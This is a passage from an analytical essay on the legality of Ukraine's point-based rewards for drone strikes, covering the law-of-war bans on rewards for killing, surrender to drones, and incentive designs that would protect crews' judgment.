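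Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of decision. *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), written for Ukrainian forces by Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that trains them, explains that commanders are liable for unlawful orders and for failing to act on violations they knew or should have known about. An official who sets a point value does not order anyone to attack a particular person, and would be much harder to hold responsible than a commander who saw video of a wrongful strike and did nothing.

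### Rewards for killing in the law of war

Britain's official manual on the law of armed conflict, published in 2004, prohibits offering rewards for killing or wounding enemies, whether all of them or only a class such as officers. It allows rewards for capturing them unharmed. Read literally, the manual would prohibit awarding 12 points for killing an infantryman, and the higher award for killing a drone operator would count as a reward for killing members of a particular class.

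Alcala nevertheless concludes that Ukraine's scheme is lawful. He reasons that it rewards acts the law already permits and does not encourage units to treat Russian soldiers as if they had no legal protection.

The British manual does not bind Ukraine, and its rule has a weak basis in international law. Bicknell (2023), in *'Wanted Dead or Alive'*, did not find it in any treaty or in the 161 rules of customary law that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2005. He traced it to the Lieber Code, which the US government issued in 1863, during the Civil War. The Confederacy had declared several Union generals outlaws for alleged crimes that included arming black soldiers. In 1906, the colonial government of Natal offered £500 for the Zulu leader Bambaata "dead or alive", then withdrew the offer after a law professor objected in The Times.

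Lawyers have justified the ban in different ways, and not all of their reasons apply to Ukraine. Early manuals linked it to treacherous killing, but a drone attack on a soldier is not treachery. The current US manual warns that rewards draw undisciplined private individuals into the fighting, which is not a problem when the rewards go to military units. Bicknell reports that the 1950s revision of the British manual based the ban on the duty to accept surrender. This reason applies to Ukraine, because a reward for killing gives soldiers a motive to ignore attempts to surrender. Ukraine's much higher reward for prisoners works against that motive when capture is possible.

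Alcala is probably right about the law as it stands, but his conclusion assumes that crews earn points only for lawful strikes. Bird and Lukomski state the same assumption, writing that the system "presumably" works this way. The published descriptions of the scheme mention no check on whether strikes are lawful.

Proelium Law, a British law firm, argues that the law of war applies to each attack separately and does not regulate an army's internal incentives. On this view, points do not affect whether a strike is lawful. The firm still asks whether incentives might influence a commander's assessment of proportionality.

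Commanders should not count the drones a unit would earn from a strike as part of the strike's military advantage. Suppose a soldier is standing beside a house where a family is sheltering. A commander must compare the expected harm to the family with the concrete and direct military advantage of killing the soldier. The drones would come later from the government, not from the soldier's death, so they are not part of that advantage.

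The duty to take precautions is the one that points for strikes are most likely to weaken. Geneva Call advises crews to confirm a target from two independent sources where feasible, identify it again during the flight, and break off the attack if they have any doubt.

The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and the use of drones in armed conflict* warns that low-resolution cameras on FPV drones often prevent operators from distinguishing lawful targets from unlawful ones. It adds that crews who cannot find a one-way drone's intended target may redirect the drone towards an uncertain or unlawful target. Points strengthen that temptation, because crews might score by hitting a substitute target but not by aborting the flight.

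Video could help enforce these duties. Harald Mundt of Geneva Call, interviewed in Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians*, said that a central database stores a recording of the drone's entire approach, which makes it easier to hold pilots accountable. Bird and Lukomski see the same benefit but concede that units might withhold video of questionable attacks. The points system, they add, does not appear to give officials a mandate to question operational decisions, and video deters crews only if they expect someone to check it for breaches.

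### A soldier raises his hands

Suppose a Russian soldier is alone in a field, twelve kilometres behind his own front line, with a rifle on his back. An FPV drone is ten seconds away. He stops, faces it and raises both hands.

A soldier who raises his arms has probably made his intention to surrender clear enough. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, quote the official commentary on Additional Protocol I, according to which a surprised soldier can surrender this way even if he still carries weapons. The case would be harder if he also ran, like the soldier in the Spartan Brigade's video, because a person who tries to escape loses this protection.

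Under the law, attackers must presume that a person of uncertain status is a civilian, but an enemy soldier remains a lawful target until he clearly shows that he is surrendering. A crew that wants points therefore has more room to interpret a soldier's ambiguous gesture in its own favour.

Lawyers disagree about whether a soldier can surrender to an aircraft. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two majors who teach law at US military institutions, set out the dispute in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). On the strict view, such a surrender never takes effect, because the crew cannot take anyone into custody. US Apache helicopter pilots in Iraq relied on legal advice to this effect when they killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte favour the more common view, that whether the surrender takes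 effect depends on the circumstances.

Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's main example is Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place and raises his hands to a small drone. The drone moves up and down to show that the operator has understood, then leads him to Ukrainian soldiers. They compare the drone to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners.

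An FPV drone deep behind Russian lines can't do that job because it carries a live explosive, may have only minutes of battery left and has nowhere to lead him. Surrender to machines can work when others are nearby to help. The Washington Post reports that in April 2026 President Zelensky described the capture of a Russian position by drones and ground robots alone, after its occupiers surrendered. He gave no place or date.

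But sparing a man is different from capturing him. Jasutis and colleagues give an example in which accepting a surrender would not be feasible. A soldier in an assault throws down his weapon fifty metres from the enemy while his comrades keep charging. The defenders would endanger themselves by stopping to take him prisoner, whereas the FPV pilot faces no such danger from steering the drone away.

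The ICRC says that attackers must not attack anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whatever technology they use, and treats evacuation and detention as practical difficulties. The US manual, as Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quote it, bars soldiers from refusing a surrender because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient. Additional Protocol I requires forces to release prisoners they cannot evacuate because of unusual combat conditions.

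On the more convincing reading, the pilot must turn the drone away if he sees the soldier's raised hands in time and can still steer. This is a real military disadvantage, since the soldier may be back in a trench the next day. If the soldier reaches for his rifle, the crew is allowed to attack him again. If the pilot can no longer stop the drone, the question is whether he took enough care beforehand.

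The incentives that points create for a pilot depend heavily on location. An attempted capture earns more points on average than a kill only if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of success. Those odds are plausible near Ukrainian infantry but not twelve kilometres behind the Russian front line, although the law protects the targeted soldier equally in both places.

The higher reward for capture gives crews near the front a good reason to look for signs of surrender, and it probably saves lives. But it does not by itself give the pilot meaningful control. A pilot who spares a man only because capture earns 120 points would have no reason to spare him if the reward fell.

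### Designs that would protect judgment

Officials could keep the points but change other parts of the scheme. The table shows which of the four conditions for meaningful human control each design would mainly protect.

| Design | Conditions it protects | Does Ukraine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deductions for wrongful strikes | Reasons, accountability | None published |
| Independent review of rejected targets and aborted strikes | Accountability, and knowledge if crews learn from the results | None published |
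| Credit for justified restraint | Reasons, time to check | None published, though a capture earns far more than a kill |
| Rewards for units, not individuals | Reasons | Yes |
| Delayed rewards | Reasons | Not by design, though delivery takes about eight days |
| No public rankings | Reasons | No, officials publish rankings |

A points deduction for wrongful strikes has to be large if investigators detect few of them. It also has to apply to strikes for which the unit claims no points, because otherwise a unit could avoid the penalty by withholding the video. The central database might make it possible to penalize these unclaimed strikes. But a deduction must not replace prosecution, or a unit with a large balance could decide that a wrongful strike is worth the lost points.

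An independent review could take a random sample of flights, including those on which the crew held fire. A 1% sample of the hits reported in October 2026 would be about 2,600 videos, or 83 a day, not counting aborted flights. A small team of lawyers and experienced pilots could probably review that many.

Credit for restraint is open to abuse and might make sparing civilians look like an optional achievement. A simpler option is to replace any drone that a crew loses by breaking off an attack for a good reason. The crew would gain nothing by inventing such cases, but would no longer lose equipment by obeying the law. The government already rewards some life-saving work. Al-Majdalani reports that crews earn more for evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot than for hitting an infantry position.

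Unit-level rewards reduce the temptation of personal gain but can increase the pressure to help comrades. Delaying rewards longer might weaken their link to individual strikes, but it would also slow the supply of drones, which is the scheme's main practical benefit.

Ending the public rankings would have fewer drawbacks. A soldier called Andrii, of the 419th Battalion of Unmanned Systems, told the National Security Journal that competition between battalions helps them improve their skills. Officials could keep some of this benefit by showing each unit privately how it compares with similar ones.

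None of these measures gives a pilot a clearer picture, which many doubtful cases require. In June 2025, a drone with a thermal camera, which sees better at night, cost as much on Brave1 Market as three basic drones. To help, officials could charge fewer points for drones with sharper cameras or fibre-optic links, just as they already change the value of a target.
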